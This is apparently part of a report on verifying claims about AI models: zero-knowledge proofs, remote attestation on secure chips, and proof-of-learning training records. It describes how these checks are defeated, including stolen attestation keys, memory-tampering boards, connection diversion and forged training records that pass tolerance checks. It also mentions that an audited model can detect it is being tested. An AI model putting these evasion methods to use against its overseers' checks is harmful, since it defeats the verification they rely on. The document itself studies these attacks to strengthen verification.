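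Given how much computation these proofs take, a developer is unlikely to prove every answer in a public service. Proving an occasional answer is much more realistic, because the developer can record a conversation and produce the proof later if asked, without making the customer wait.

### Proving how a developer trained a model

Training is harder to prove because it repeats a larger computation many times. A proof has to cover every update to the weights and show that each step started from the weights the previous step produced.

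In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first practical protocols for proving how a model was trained. The protocols were for logistic regression, a simple statistical method with no hidden layers. For a model with about 1,000 weights, committing and proving took over an hour, and the proof was 350 megabytes. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published Kaizen, which could prove the training of a neural network, an image classifier with 10 million weights. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove each training step, but that a verifier could check the proof in 0.13 seconds.

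An ordinary graphics chip does such a step in well under a second, so proving the step probably takes at least a thousand times as long as running it. A run of 10,000 steps would take about 102 days to prove. For the imaginary developer's 10^25 FLOP, a proof that needed a thousand times as much computation as the twelve days of training would occupy the same ten thousand chips for about 32 years.

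A proof of training, if it ever became practical, would show that the committed data and the declared number of steps were enough to produce these exact weights, which no test of the finished model can show. The developer couldn't secretly add a pirated book to the data, because the weights would come out differently. The verifier could also calculate the FLOP from the number of steps.

A proof of training works only if the verifier knows how the initial weights were chosen. Otherwise, a developer could take them from a model it had already trained on pirated books, then prove only the later training. Training normally starts from random weights, so the developer could be required to generate them from a seed of the kind Kroll and colleagues designed for lotteries. Someone would still need to check that the committed data were licensed.

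Other researchers have tried to prove narrower claims about training. Confidential-DPproof (2024) lets a developer prove that it used differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. The proof took 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights, and the verifier had to stay online throughout. In proof-of-learning, the verifier repeats parts of the training from a saved record, which takes much less computation but doesn't provide a mathematical guarantee.

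### Private audits of a committed model

A developer can avoid most of this computation by proving a test result instead of the whole training history. ZkAudit (2024), by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, was designed for audits that keep both the training data and the weights secret. For example, if a photographer wanted to know whether a developer used her pictures, the developer could run an agreed search over its committed data and prove the answer. But ZkAudit also proves the training that links the data to the model. Liang and colleagues report that this takes 328 seconds per step with MobileNet, so the total time still rises with the length of the training run.

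Liang and colleagues leave out the training. The auditor and developer agree on how to score the model, and the developer commits to its weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this, so the developer can't train on them in advance. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score.

Kang and colleagues had proposed a similar procedure for checking a classifier's accuracy, in which both sides also deposit money that they lose if they cheat. Measuring accuracy to within 5 percentage points took 600 images and cost about $100 for their smallest network. Getting within 1 point took almost 15,000 images and about $2,500. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) presents attacks that use forged data against model certificates, and finds that this procedure is not vulnerable to them.

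The usual score for a language model is how much probability it gives to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. This score is well suited to checking some claims, such as a developer's claim that it trained a model further on medical papers. In one published case, such training lowered the average error score on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, so an auditor could ask for a proof that the error score on new papers is close to 1. An auditor could also compare scores for texts about two groups of people, or look for an unusually good score on a private document, which would suggest that the model had memorised it.

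The method is less suited to checking the claim that a model refuses requests for help with making chemical weapons. Liang and colleagues suggest scoring the model on a set of refusals. But a model can give a high probability to a standard refusal and still sometimes write the instructions, or give it a low probability because it words its refusals differently. A better test would be to generate the model's answers, prove that they came from the committed weights, and let the auditor read them.

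The number of tests is also a problem. As calculated earlier, an auditor needs about 300,000 clean tests to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. For a model with 13 billion weights, each proof takes 131 seconds, so proving all the tests would take one chip about 15 months, or a hundred chips four and a half days. A determined regulator could pay for that, but the leading companies' models are probably much larger and their answers longer, which would make proving take longer.

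### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a developer ran a certain computation doesn't show that the model is safe. Ghodsi and colleagues note that their method catches only mistakes in running the network, not mistakes the network itself makes. If a model gives a user instructions for a weapon, the developer can produce a valid proof that the committed model wrote them. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a general guarantee of safety, since each one covers only a stated score on chosen texts.

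The verifier also needs evidence that the public service uses the audited weights. The developer can prove that some of the service's answers came from the weights in the same commitment, or the verifier can use another method, such as recomputing outputs on trusted hardware. However, the proof covers a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers. If the service runs the original, its answers may sometimes differ from the copy's, and an honest developer could fail the check.

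Even a proof for every answer would not show how much computation the provider did. Gong and colleagues point out that a provider can choose secret weights that make it possible to get the same result with much less computation. A buyer who pays for a large model might therefore get only the computation of a small one.

The constraints also need checking. If the software that produces them leaves one out, a dishonest prover can insert any number at that point and the proof will still pass. An outsider can inspect the constraints without seeing the weights, because the constraints depend only on the public architecture, but they have to be right for every layer.

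Proofs are least useful for claims about what a developer did not do, because proving that one model was run doesn't rule out that the developer also ran another. This limitation matters most when the prover is a government. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use, and judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. Such a state probably couldn't forge a proof, but it could choose which computations to prove.

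## Secure hardware that reports which software it runs

Proving cryptographically that a language model produced a given output can take more than a thousand times as long as running the model. Secure hardware can provide similar evidence with only a few per cent of extra computing time, because the chip just signs a statement of which software it has loaded. But the verifier has to trust the chip, the company that made it and, as recent attacks have shown, anyone who can open the server.

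### How remote attestation works

Suppose the imaginary developer wants to show an auditor that a certain server is running the model whose hash it published. Remote attestation would take these steps:

1. At the factory, the chip's maker puts a private key inside the chip, where no software should be able to read it. The maker signs the matching public key to certify that it belongs to a genuine chip.
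2. When the server starts, a small built-in program measures the next piece of software, which means hashing it and recording the hash, before handing over control. That software measures the piece after it, and so on up to the program that runs the model, which hashes the weights.
3. The auditor sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the random number and the recorded hashes.
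5. The auditor checks both signatures and the random number, then compares the hashes with the ones it expected.

In step 2, software can add to the record but can't overwrite it. The chip joins each new hash to the previous value and hashes the two together, so one short string depends on which software loaded and in what order. A malicious program can't remove itself from the record, because the previous program measured it before it ran. The random number prevents the developer from saving a good report, loading different software and sending the old report again.

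Each step requires the auditor to trust somebody:

| Step | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|
| Key in the chip | The maker has not leaked the key or certified keys for fake chips, and nobody has extracted the key since |
| Measurement | The built-in program, which nothing else measures, and each later program that measures the next |
| Random number | Only the auditor's own method of choosing it |
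| Signed report | The chip's design, which must stop other software from altering the record or requesting false signatures |
| Comparison | Whoever inspected the source code and worked out the expected hash |

Attestation differs from secure boot, in which a device refuses to start software that its maker hasn't signed. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, so the device holds no secrets. Attestation needs a private key that nobody can read, because anyone who extracts it can sign a report about software that the chip never loaded.

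### From trusted platform modules to AI chips

Computer makers began installing trusted platform modules in the early 2000s. These small, separate chips store measurements and sign reports about them. A module can report what a computer loaded, but it doesn't hide a running program from the computer's owner.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) added that protection. SGX creates an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and that no other software, including the operating system, can access. Enclaves are one kind of trusted execution environment, but people often use the two terms interchangeably.

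Early enclaves were too small and slow for neural networks. SGX had 128 megabytes of protected memory, while the image classifier VGG-16 takes up more than 500. An ordinary graphics processor (GPU) was also at least 50 times faster than the enclave. In *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), the enclave therefore gave the matrix multiplications to a GPU that the verifier did not have to trust, and checked the results with Freivalds' test. The enclave did the remaining steps itself, which for VGG-16 were about 1.5 per cent of the computation.

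Because the weights don't change between inputs, the enclave could do part of Freivalds' test in advance and keep the results instead of the weights. This cut the memory the enclave needed for VGG-16 from 550 megabytes to 36. With a 50-layer network, the chance that the enclave would accept a wrong answer from the GPU was less than one in 22 billion.

Slalom could also hide the user's input from the GPU. Suppose the enclave needs to multiply a secret input, 5, by a weight of 3. It picks a random number in advance, such as 40, and computes 3 × 40 = 120. It then sends the GPU 5 + 40 = 45, receives 135, and subtracts 120 to get 15. The real system uses each random number only once and does arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so the number sent to the GPU reveals nothing about the input.

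With these methods, Slalom ran VGG-16 about 20 times faster than the enclave could alone, or 11 times faster if it also hid the input. The gain was smaller for MobileNet, a network that does little computation per layer. Slalom did not hide the weights from the server, and Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. Training changes the weights at every step, so the enclave can't reuse checks it prepared in advance.

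In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked industry and academia to develop security features for the AI chips themselves. NVIDIA's Hopper chips (including the H100) and later Blackwell chips have such features, which NVIDIA calls "confidential computing". The main processor runs the software in a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The GPU starts in a protected mode, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU. The verifier receives one report about the virtual machine and another about the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted traffic only after both reports pass the check.

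Intel plans to drop SGX after its next generation of server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. SGX's replacement, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine, so developers don't have to rewrite their programs. But the verifier has to trust an entire operating system, whereas an SGX enclave can contain much less software.

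### What the protection costs

Researchers have measured how much this protection slows computation on several generations of hardware. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, tested a range of language models. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, compared NVIDIA's H100 GPU with Intel CPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, produced the newest figures by running the same jobs on the same server with the protection on and off.

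| Study | Hardware | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Hopper GPUs | Most typical queries | Below 7%, and almost nothing for larger models and longer texts |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 GPU | Inference | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor | Inference | Usually under 10% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two linked Intel processors with TDX | Inference | 12–24% |
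| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight B200 GPUs | Inference, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 GPUs | Inference with unsuitable settings, or short answers to long prompts | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200 GPUs | Training | 10–13% |

The protection hardly slows the calculations inside a GPU. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the data that passes in and out. The main processor controls a GPU by sending it many small instructions, and on the B200 encryption raised the time for each from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test that sent 181 instructions for each step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions together, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and the hardware has to encrypt those too.

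These slowdowns are small compared with those from cryptographic proofs. At the measured rate, the imaginary developer's twelve-day training run would take one or two days longer, whereas a proof might occupy the same chips for decades. But nobody knows whether the rate would hold for ten thousand chips, because the measurements come from a single server with eight. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in a low figure. They measured only the slowdown and assumed that the protection works.

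### A private audit inside an enclave

In an audit, the developer wants to keep its model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its test questions secret. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure that runs the test on the model inside an enclave, so that neither party sees the other's data.

The enclave starts from published software and creates a pair of encryption keys. It puts the public key in an attestation report, so both sides can check which software will receive their data. The developer encrypts its weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts its questions and scoring program the same way. The enclave decrypts everything, hashes it and runs the test in a sandbox, which isolates the model and the auditor's program from the software that signs the result.

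The enclave releases only one overall result. This protects the developer, which can't inspect the auditor's program, because a single score can reveal very little about several gigabytes of weights. The enclave then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and publishes it in a public log.

A customer can later use the model through another enclave, which loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record of the prompt, the answer, and the model's hash and audit result. If the model gives a harmful answer, the customer can show a regulator that an audited model produced it. Each session starts with empty memory, so nothing remains from earlier customers.

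The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves. These had no GPU and limited memory, so the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries, and conversations that might provoke toxic answers:

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights |
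|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times, but that matches the cost of using an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave itself only doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. The rest of the difference came from having no GPU.

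An auditor would need 300,000 tests without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. If each answer is 100 tokens long, one machine running at the prototype's speed would need about six months and $1,700. The GPU would need under two days and $36. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a protected GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but the measurements on NVIDIA's chips suggest it could cost much less.

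The rounding is a problem for the audit because a developer can have the rounded model audited and then deploy the original, with a signed statement that the rounded model was made from it. This statement doesn't show that the two models behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues call the rounded model a valid approximation, but in their own test its share of correct answers was 7.5 percentage points lower than the original's. A protected GPU with enough memory would avoid this problem by running the audit on the original.

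The audit also requires trust in Amazon, which supplies both the enclave technology and the machines. The enclave hides the test questions from the developer, but the model still receives them and can detect that it is being tested.

### When the owner is the attacker

Cloud customers ordinarily use enclaves to protect themselves against the company that runs the machine. In AI verification, that company is often the prover, so it has a motive to forge the report, and it can open the server at any time. *TEE.fail*, a study by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, examined whether enclaves remain secure against someone with this kind of physical access.

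The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers had built a device for under $1,000 that records the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to obtain secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that official checks had rated as trustworthy. They also showed that an attacker could use the stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads with no protection, while a verifier received false reports with valid signatures.

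In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a small circuit board that makes a server's memory silently lose new data, so the processor continues with old data as if it were current. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel's TDX, the researchers could forge attestation reports. The effect on AMD's equivalent was more limited. The board cost under $200, and an attacker who already controlled the server's software would need only brief physical access to install it, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

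Intel and AMD accepted the findings but replied that their products aren't meant to resist attacks that require physical access. The weakness that *DDRop* uses is in the hardware, so a simple software update can't fix it. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix for *TEE.fail* either. Their position is reasonable for products sold mainly to customers of large cloud companies, where guards keep strangers away from the servers. It doesn't help a verifier who suspects the servers' operator, because the operator controls physical access to them.

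In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack that let a malicious cloud company read protected memory on AMD processors and forge reports. AMD issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Since attestation covers the firmware, a verifier can refuse reports from machines that haven't installed the update. Reports signed before the update are still in doubt, because anyone who had found the flaw earlier could have forged them.

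A report identifies the software but not necessarily the machine that is answering, so an attacker may not need to forge anything. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The systems affected included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

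How much attestation is worth therefore depends on who might cheat:

| Possible cheat | Access to the server | Value of attestation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An outside hacker, or another customer of the same cloud company | Software only | Good, if the firmware is up to date |
| The cloud company's remote administrators | Control of most software | Fairly good, until someone finds the next flaw like Fabricked |
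| A developer that rents chips from an independent cloud company | None physically | Fairly good, unless the cloud company helps it cheat |
| A developer or state that owns the data centre | Unlimited | Weak, unless someone else controls physical access |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative takes a similar view. It thinks confidential computing can be used today, at a limited scale, to check computations that aren't very sensitive, but that verifying the most sensitive ones will require serious investment in data centre security.

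Better physical security would help even if it couldn't keep a determined state out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that verification hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than absolutely tamper-proof, so that inspectors can tell if someone has opened it. Tamper evidence is a more realistic goal, since an owner with enough time can probably open anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency works on the same principle. But inspectors have to visit often enough to find a broken seal before it matters, and the attacks above needed only brief access or inexpensive equipment.

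An owner could fake a single audit with one stolen key. But if a verifier had a list of ten thousand chips and expected a separate report from each, the owner would need many more keys, and more people would know about the fraud.

### The right hash for the wrong program

A genuine report from an undamaged chip shows that the chip loaded a program with a certain hash, but not that the program does what the verifier thinks. Someone has to read the source code to check that, and there can be a lot of it because a protected virtual machine can contain an entire operating system. If the program has a flaw, an attacker can take control of it after it loads, and the measurement taken at the start will still match.

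The hash may also leave out something important. If the imaginary developer's attested program loads whatever weights it finds on a disk, the report would be the same for the audited model and for a cheaper one, unless the program also measured the weights. Even with the right weights, the developer could change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Ruiloba Portilla warns that such a change can alter a model's behaviour dramatically without users knowing. A useful report would therefore have to cover the program, the weights, the system prompt and any filters on the answers.

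Attestation can also confirm the result of a bad test. If the auditor's questions about chemical weapons are too easy to refuse, the enclave will sign a good score even if the model is unsafe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for treaties, where states could perfectly verify that a model scores below a limit that doesn't reduce the danger.

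An attested program could support the claim that training took under 10^25 FLOP by counting the operations and signing the total along with the hash of the finished weights. This would be good evidence about that run if the chips were secure, but it would not rule out a second run on chips that sent no reports.

### Whose key is it?

Reports from the chips described here depend on keys that American companies certify. A Chinese ministry checking an American developer would have to believe that Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or Amazon had not certified a key for a chip that doesn't exist, and that the US government had not told them to. A Chinese developer that uses American chips worries instead that the chips might leak its weights, or that someone abroad might be able to switch the chips off.

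In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips be able to report their location. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A government that suspects a chip of having hidden functions has little reason to believe a report that the chip signs, although this dispute was not about attestation keys. American officials would probably distrust keys from a Chinese chipmaker for the same reason.

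Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification inside the chip. One remedy, which they list as an unsolved research problem, would be to publish the chip's design, scan samples of the finished chips and check that the two match. Even a perfect match would not show what the maker had done with its signing key.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which report to believe. An audit on one American and one Chinese chip might persuade both governments, since a forger would have to corrupt both chips. But both chips would have to hold the model's weights and the test questions, so a flaw in either could expose them. A developer with a valuable model may not accept that added risk.

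Baker and colleagues also consider monitoring devices outside the chip. Both sides could inspect these before installing them, and some could be added to chips already in use.

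## Checking a record of how a model was trained

A verifier that does not trust any chipmaker's key can still check a computation by repeating part of it on its own machines. Checking a training run this way requires the developer to save the data, the order in which it used them, the settings, and copies of the weights made during the run.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure with two intended uses. The owner of a stolen model could prove that it trained the model, and a company that spreads training over other people's computers could check that those computers did the work. Neither use requires changing the training beyond keeping extra records.

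### Repeating selected segments

Each step of training uses a small batch of examples. Proof-of-learning works like this:

1. The developer saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples it used in each step, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in a step.
2. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it with a date.
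3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random. If the developer started from an earlier model, it has to supply a record for that model too.
4. The verifier chooses some segments, each consisting of the k steps between two saved copies. It checks the examples against their hashes and repeats the steps.
5. It measures the distance between its own result and the developer's next saved copy, and accepts the segment if the distance is within a set tolerance.

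Verifiers usually measure the distance between the recorded weights and their own as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If a model had only two weights, and the developer recorded (0.50, 1.20) where the verifier got (0.53, 1.16), the distance would be √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The verifier would accept this with a tolerance of 0.1 but not with a tolerance of 0.01.

The check in step 3 stops a thief from starting with someone else's finished model and claiming that its weights were set at random. The check is quite sensitive. In the experiments, one network's weights no longer looked random after an average of seven training steps, and the other's after just one. At that point, both networks still classified images barely better than chance.

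These experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, and two collections of 50,000 small training photographs. Each network went through its photographs 200 times, which took 78,000 steps. To choose a tolerance, Jia and colleagues measured how far an honest repetition of the training differs from the original and how far apart two separately trained models end up. The tolerance has to lie between these two distances.

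Repeating ResNet-20's training one step at a time gave an error of about 0.1 per cent of the distance between two separately trained models. Repeating the whole run without restarting from saved copies gave an error of 96 per cent of that distance, even though the starting weights, the data and their order were the same. Comparing only the final weights would therefore be useless, since an honest repetition ends up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model does.

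The developer can use less storage by keeping fewer copies of the weights, but checking then takes more computation. For example, saving ResNet-20's 270,000 weights every 12 steps produces 6,500 copies, or about 7 gigabytes at the usual 4 bytes per weight. If the verifier checks one segment for each pass through the photographs, it repeats 2,400 steps, which is 3 per cent of the training. If the developer saves a copy only once per pass, as many developers do anyway, the copies take up about 0.2 gigabytes, but each segment is then a whole pass, so checking one segment per pass means repeating all the training.

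Storage grows with the size of the model. Saving 6,500 copies of a model with 100 billion weights, at 2 bytes per weight, would take 1.3 million gigabytes.

### Random checks and suspicious jumps

A verifier that can repeat only a few segments of a training run could choose them at random. If a tenth of the segments are false, 30 checks will find at least one about 96 per cent of the time, because the probability of missing them all is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. This works equally well for long and short runs, because only the share of false segments matters.

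Random checks are unlikely to find a single false segment. If one segment in 6,500 is false, thirty checks have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. A thief might need only one false segment, to join the record of a short, cheap training run to a record of further training on the stolen model. All the other segments would be genuine.

Jia and colleagues check the segments of the training record in which the weights changed most. Honest training usually takes small steps, so a forged record that joins two unrelated models shows an unusually large jump where they meet. In their test, this jump was much larger than any honest update, and checking the largest update in each pass through the data, 200 steps in total, always found it. Checking 200 steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

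A forger who knows the rule for choosing segments can predict which ones the verifier will check. Jia and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and suggested adding some random checks or testing the model's accuracy at intervals. They also conjectured, with support from experiments on small networks, that forging a record by working backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much work as training. The conjecture barely covered forgers who weren't trying to reconstruct real training.

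### Forged records that passed

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported that they could produce a record that passed verification with significantly less work than honest training takes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the inventors of proof-of-learning, examined both claims in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They agreed that the method was insecure but thought Zhang and colleagues had understated the problem. One of the earlier attacks did not work for either team. Another worked only when the saved copies were far apart and the tolerance was generous, and the verifier can refuse both conditions.

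Fang and colleagues found attacks that didn't depend on such settings. They identified two assumptions that had failed:

- **One fixed tolerance suits every update.** Honest updates vary in size during training, so a tolerance wide enough for the large ones is too loose for the small ones. By exploiting this, the researchers got forged records accepted even when the verifier checked every segment. Each forged update cost less than running the network once on a batch of data, while an honest training step costs about three times as much as such a run.
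- **The largest updates represent the rest.** When the verifier checked the five largest updates in each pass, a forger could make sure that those five were valid and leave the others false. The forger had to do some real training, but only for the updates that the verifier would check.

Their proposed defence against the loose tolerance is to scale it to the update. If g is the developer's update to the weights and g′ is the verifier's, the verifier accepts only if

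distance between g and g′ < α × the length of the shorter update.

With α = 1, the two updates must also point within 60 degrees of each other, because the gap between them is then the shortest side of the triangle they form. This rule stopped all the attacks that Fang and colleagues knew of, including their own. They could not prove that it was the best possible, because the size of errors in honest training depends on the chips and software used.

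They also found no practical way for someone who has the finished weights to find a valid training history with less computation than training takes, but they left open whether one exists. Separately trained copies of ResNet-20 ended up with weights about 71 units apart, while the weights themselves had a length of about 55, so a thief is very unlikely to arrive at the same model by chance. But Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could make proof-of-learning provably secure without a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version that resists forgery as an unsolved problem.

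### Why honest repetitions differ

The verifier needs a tolerance only because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

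An AI chip divides each large sum among thousands of parallel calculations. Different types of chip divide the work differently and have different delays in fetching data, so they add the numbers in different orders and get slightly different results. These differences, called nondeterminism, grow during training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

Software settings that force a fixed order don't solve the problem. Jia and colleagues used such settings to repeat a training run of ResNet-20, and the resulting model was still 57 per cent as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The settings also slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results from repeated runs on one type of chip, but not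 from runs on different types.

In one method, the developer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer, which removes most of the small differences between their chips' results. A few remain when a result falls almost exactly between two rounded values. For example, if the developer's chip gives 0.3500001 and the auditor's gives 0.3499999, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.4 and 0.3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when its own result is close to the boundary.

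Srivastava and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and training GPT-2 further on Shakespeare. They used three types of NVIDIA chip, and in every combination the auditor got exactly the same weights as the trainer. The auditor corrected only about 20 to 25 roundings per step, a few in every hundred million recorded. Recording the roundings made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Higher-precision arithmetic is also slower.

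The record of roundings is large because nobody knows in advance which ones the auditor will need. For ResNet-50, it took more than 90 megabytes per step after compression. The full run of about 78,000 steps would therefore produce about 7 terabytes of records for a model that fits in 0.1 gigabytes. For GPT-2, the record took about 20 megabytes per step, while saving the weights at every step would have taken 140 times as much storage.

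Exact agreement makes disputes much easier to settle. The trainer and the auditor each hash their saved weights, then combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat this until one hash covers the whole run. If the final hashes match, so do all the saved weights. If they don't, the two sides compare the hashes for each half of the run, then keep halving the part that disagrees. With 78,000 saved copies, 17 comparisons are enough to find the first disagreement. A judge can then repeat only the training step where it occurred, which exposes a dishonest trainer and protects an honest one from a false accusation.

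The auditor has to repeat the whole training run to reach this point. That is reasonable for a customer who suspects a small training service, but a regulator that did it for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together. The method still takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof of training. Srivastava and colleagues could train and audit one step of a small image classifier in about six seconds.

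If spot checks used the same rounding method, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero and rule out forgeries that rely on a nonzero tolerance. A false segment that nobody reruns would still go undetected. A dishonest trainer might also choose its recorded roundings to influence the result. Srivastava and colleagues think it could do little this way, since it can affect only a few close cases and still has to use the agreed data, but they leave a full analysis to later work. They also leave open how to adapt the method to training spread over many machines, as it is for all the largest models.

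### What a model remembers of its training data

Proof-of-learning was designed to catch people who want to avoid the cost of training. A developer that wants to hide what it trained on may be willing to spend more than an honest run would cost. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) aimed to catch such developers. Shavit had already sketched a system in which inspectors use training records to enforce rules on large training runs.

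In their proposal, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and saved weights. Repeating segments of the training remains the most reliable check, but they add one that takes much less computation because it only requires running the saved models. It relies on a language model being unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, an advantage that gradually fades. They believed nobody had documented this effect before.

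They measure the effect by comparing a model's prediction error on a training text with its average error on held-out texts, which it never trained on:

memorisation = average error on held-out texts − error on this text.

Suppose the average error on held-out texts is 3.20 and the error on one training text is 3.00. Memorisation of that text is the difference, 0.20. If it was 0.01 in the previous saved copy, it rose by 0.19 during the segment. This suggests that the developer used the text in that segment, as the transcript claims. One text is weak evidence because some texts are easier to predict than others, so the verifier checks a sample of texts from each segment.

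The same jumps can show whether the developer skipped some of the declared data. A verifier first finds the jump size that 10 per cent of held-out texts fall at or below. Perhaps only 1 per cent of texts that the model really trained on have jumps that small. If the developer skipped half of a segment, about 5.5 per cent of the segment's texts would have them (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10). Dividing this by 10 per cent gives an estimated upper limit of 55 per cent on the share skipped, close to the true 50. Because this is an upper limit, a high result is a reason to repeat the segment, not proof of cheating.

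Added data are harder to detect, because the verifier doesn't have the added texts to test the model on. But extra training usually changes the weights more, so the verifier can look for training segments with unusually large weight changes and rerun those.

Choi and colleagues tested these methods on a version of GPT-2 that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving the weights 18 times:

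| Cheat | What gives it away | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the records of two separate runs | A large jump in the weights, and no memorisation of data from before the join | Detected |
| Inventing intermediate weights to hide the jump | No memorisation of the declared data | Detected by testing 1% of the data |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Too many texts with small jumps in memorisation | Distinguished from honest training by testing 1% of the data |
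| Adding 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights | Missed by the memorisation test, detected by repeating the segment |

They also looked at Pythia, a family of openly released models whose makers published the exact order of the training data. The memorisation effect was clearer in the version with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Srivastava and colleagues were more doubtful, noting that models may not always memorise recent data this way.

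The new tests would take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. For the imaginary developer's run of 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand chips could complete them in less than four hours. Repeating segments would require additional computation, and in the GPT-2 experiment a single segment was about 6 per cent of the run.

A transcript could also be internally consistent but describe the wrong training. The developer might choose convenient starting weights, or design false data that lead to the model it already has. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Any change to the data changes both, so the developer can't tailor the data to particular starting weights. The developer may add one small number it chooses to the hash, so that it can run several experiments on the same data.

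### Cheats that remain

Choi and colleagues call their methods an opening proposal and list several kinds of cheating that the methods would not catch. A developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments, make small direct changes to the weights, or misreport settings such as the learning rate to disguise a large change. The developer could also combine several cheats so that each hides the evidence of another. Choi and colleagues did not test whether a developer could do all this without making the model worse.

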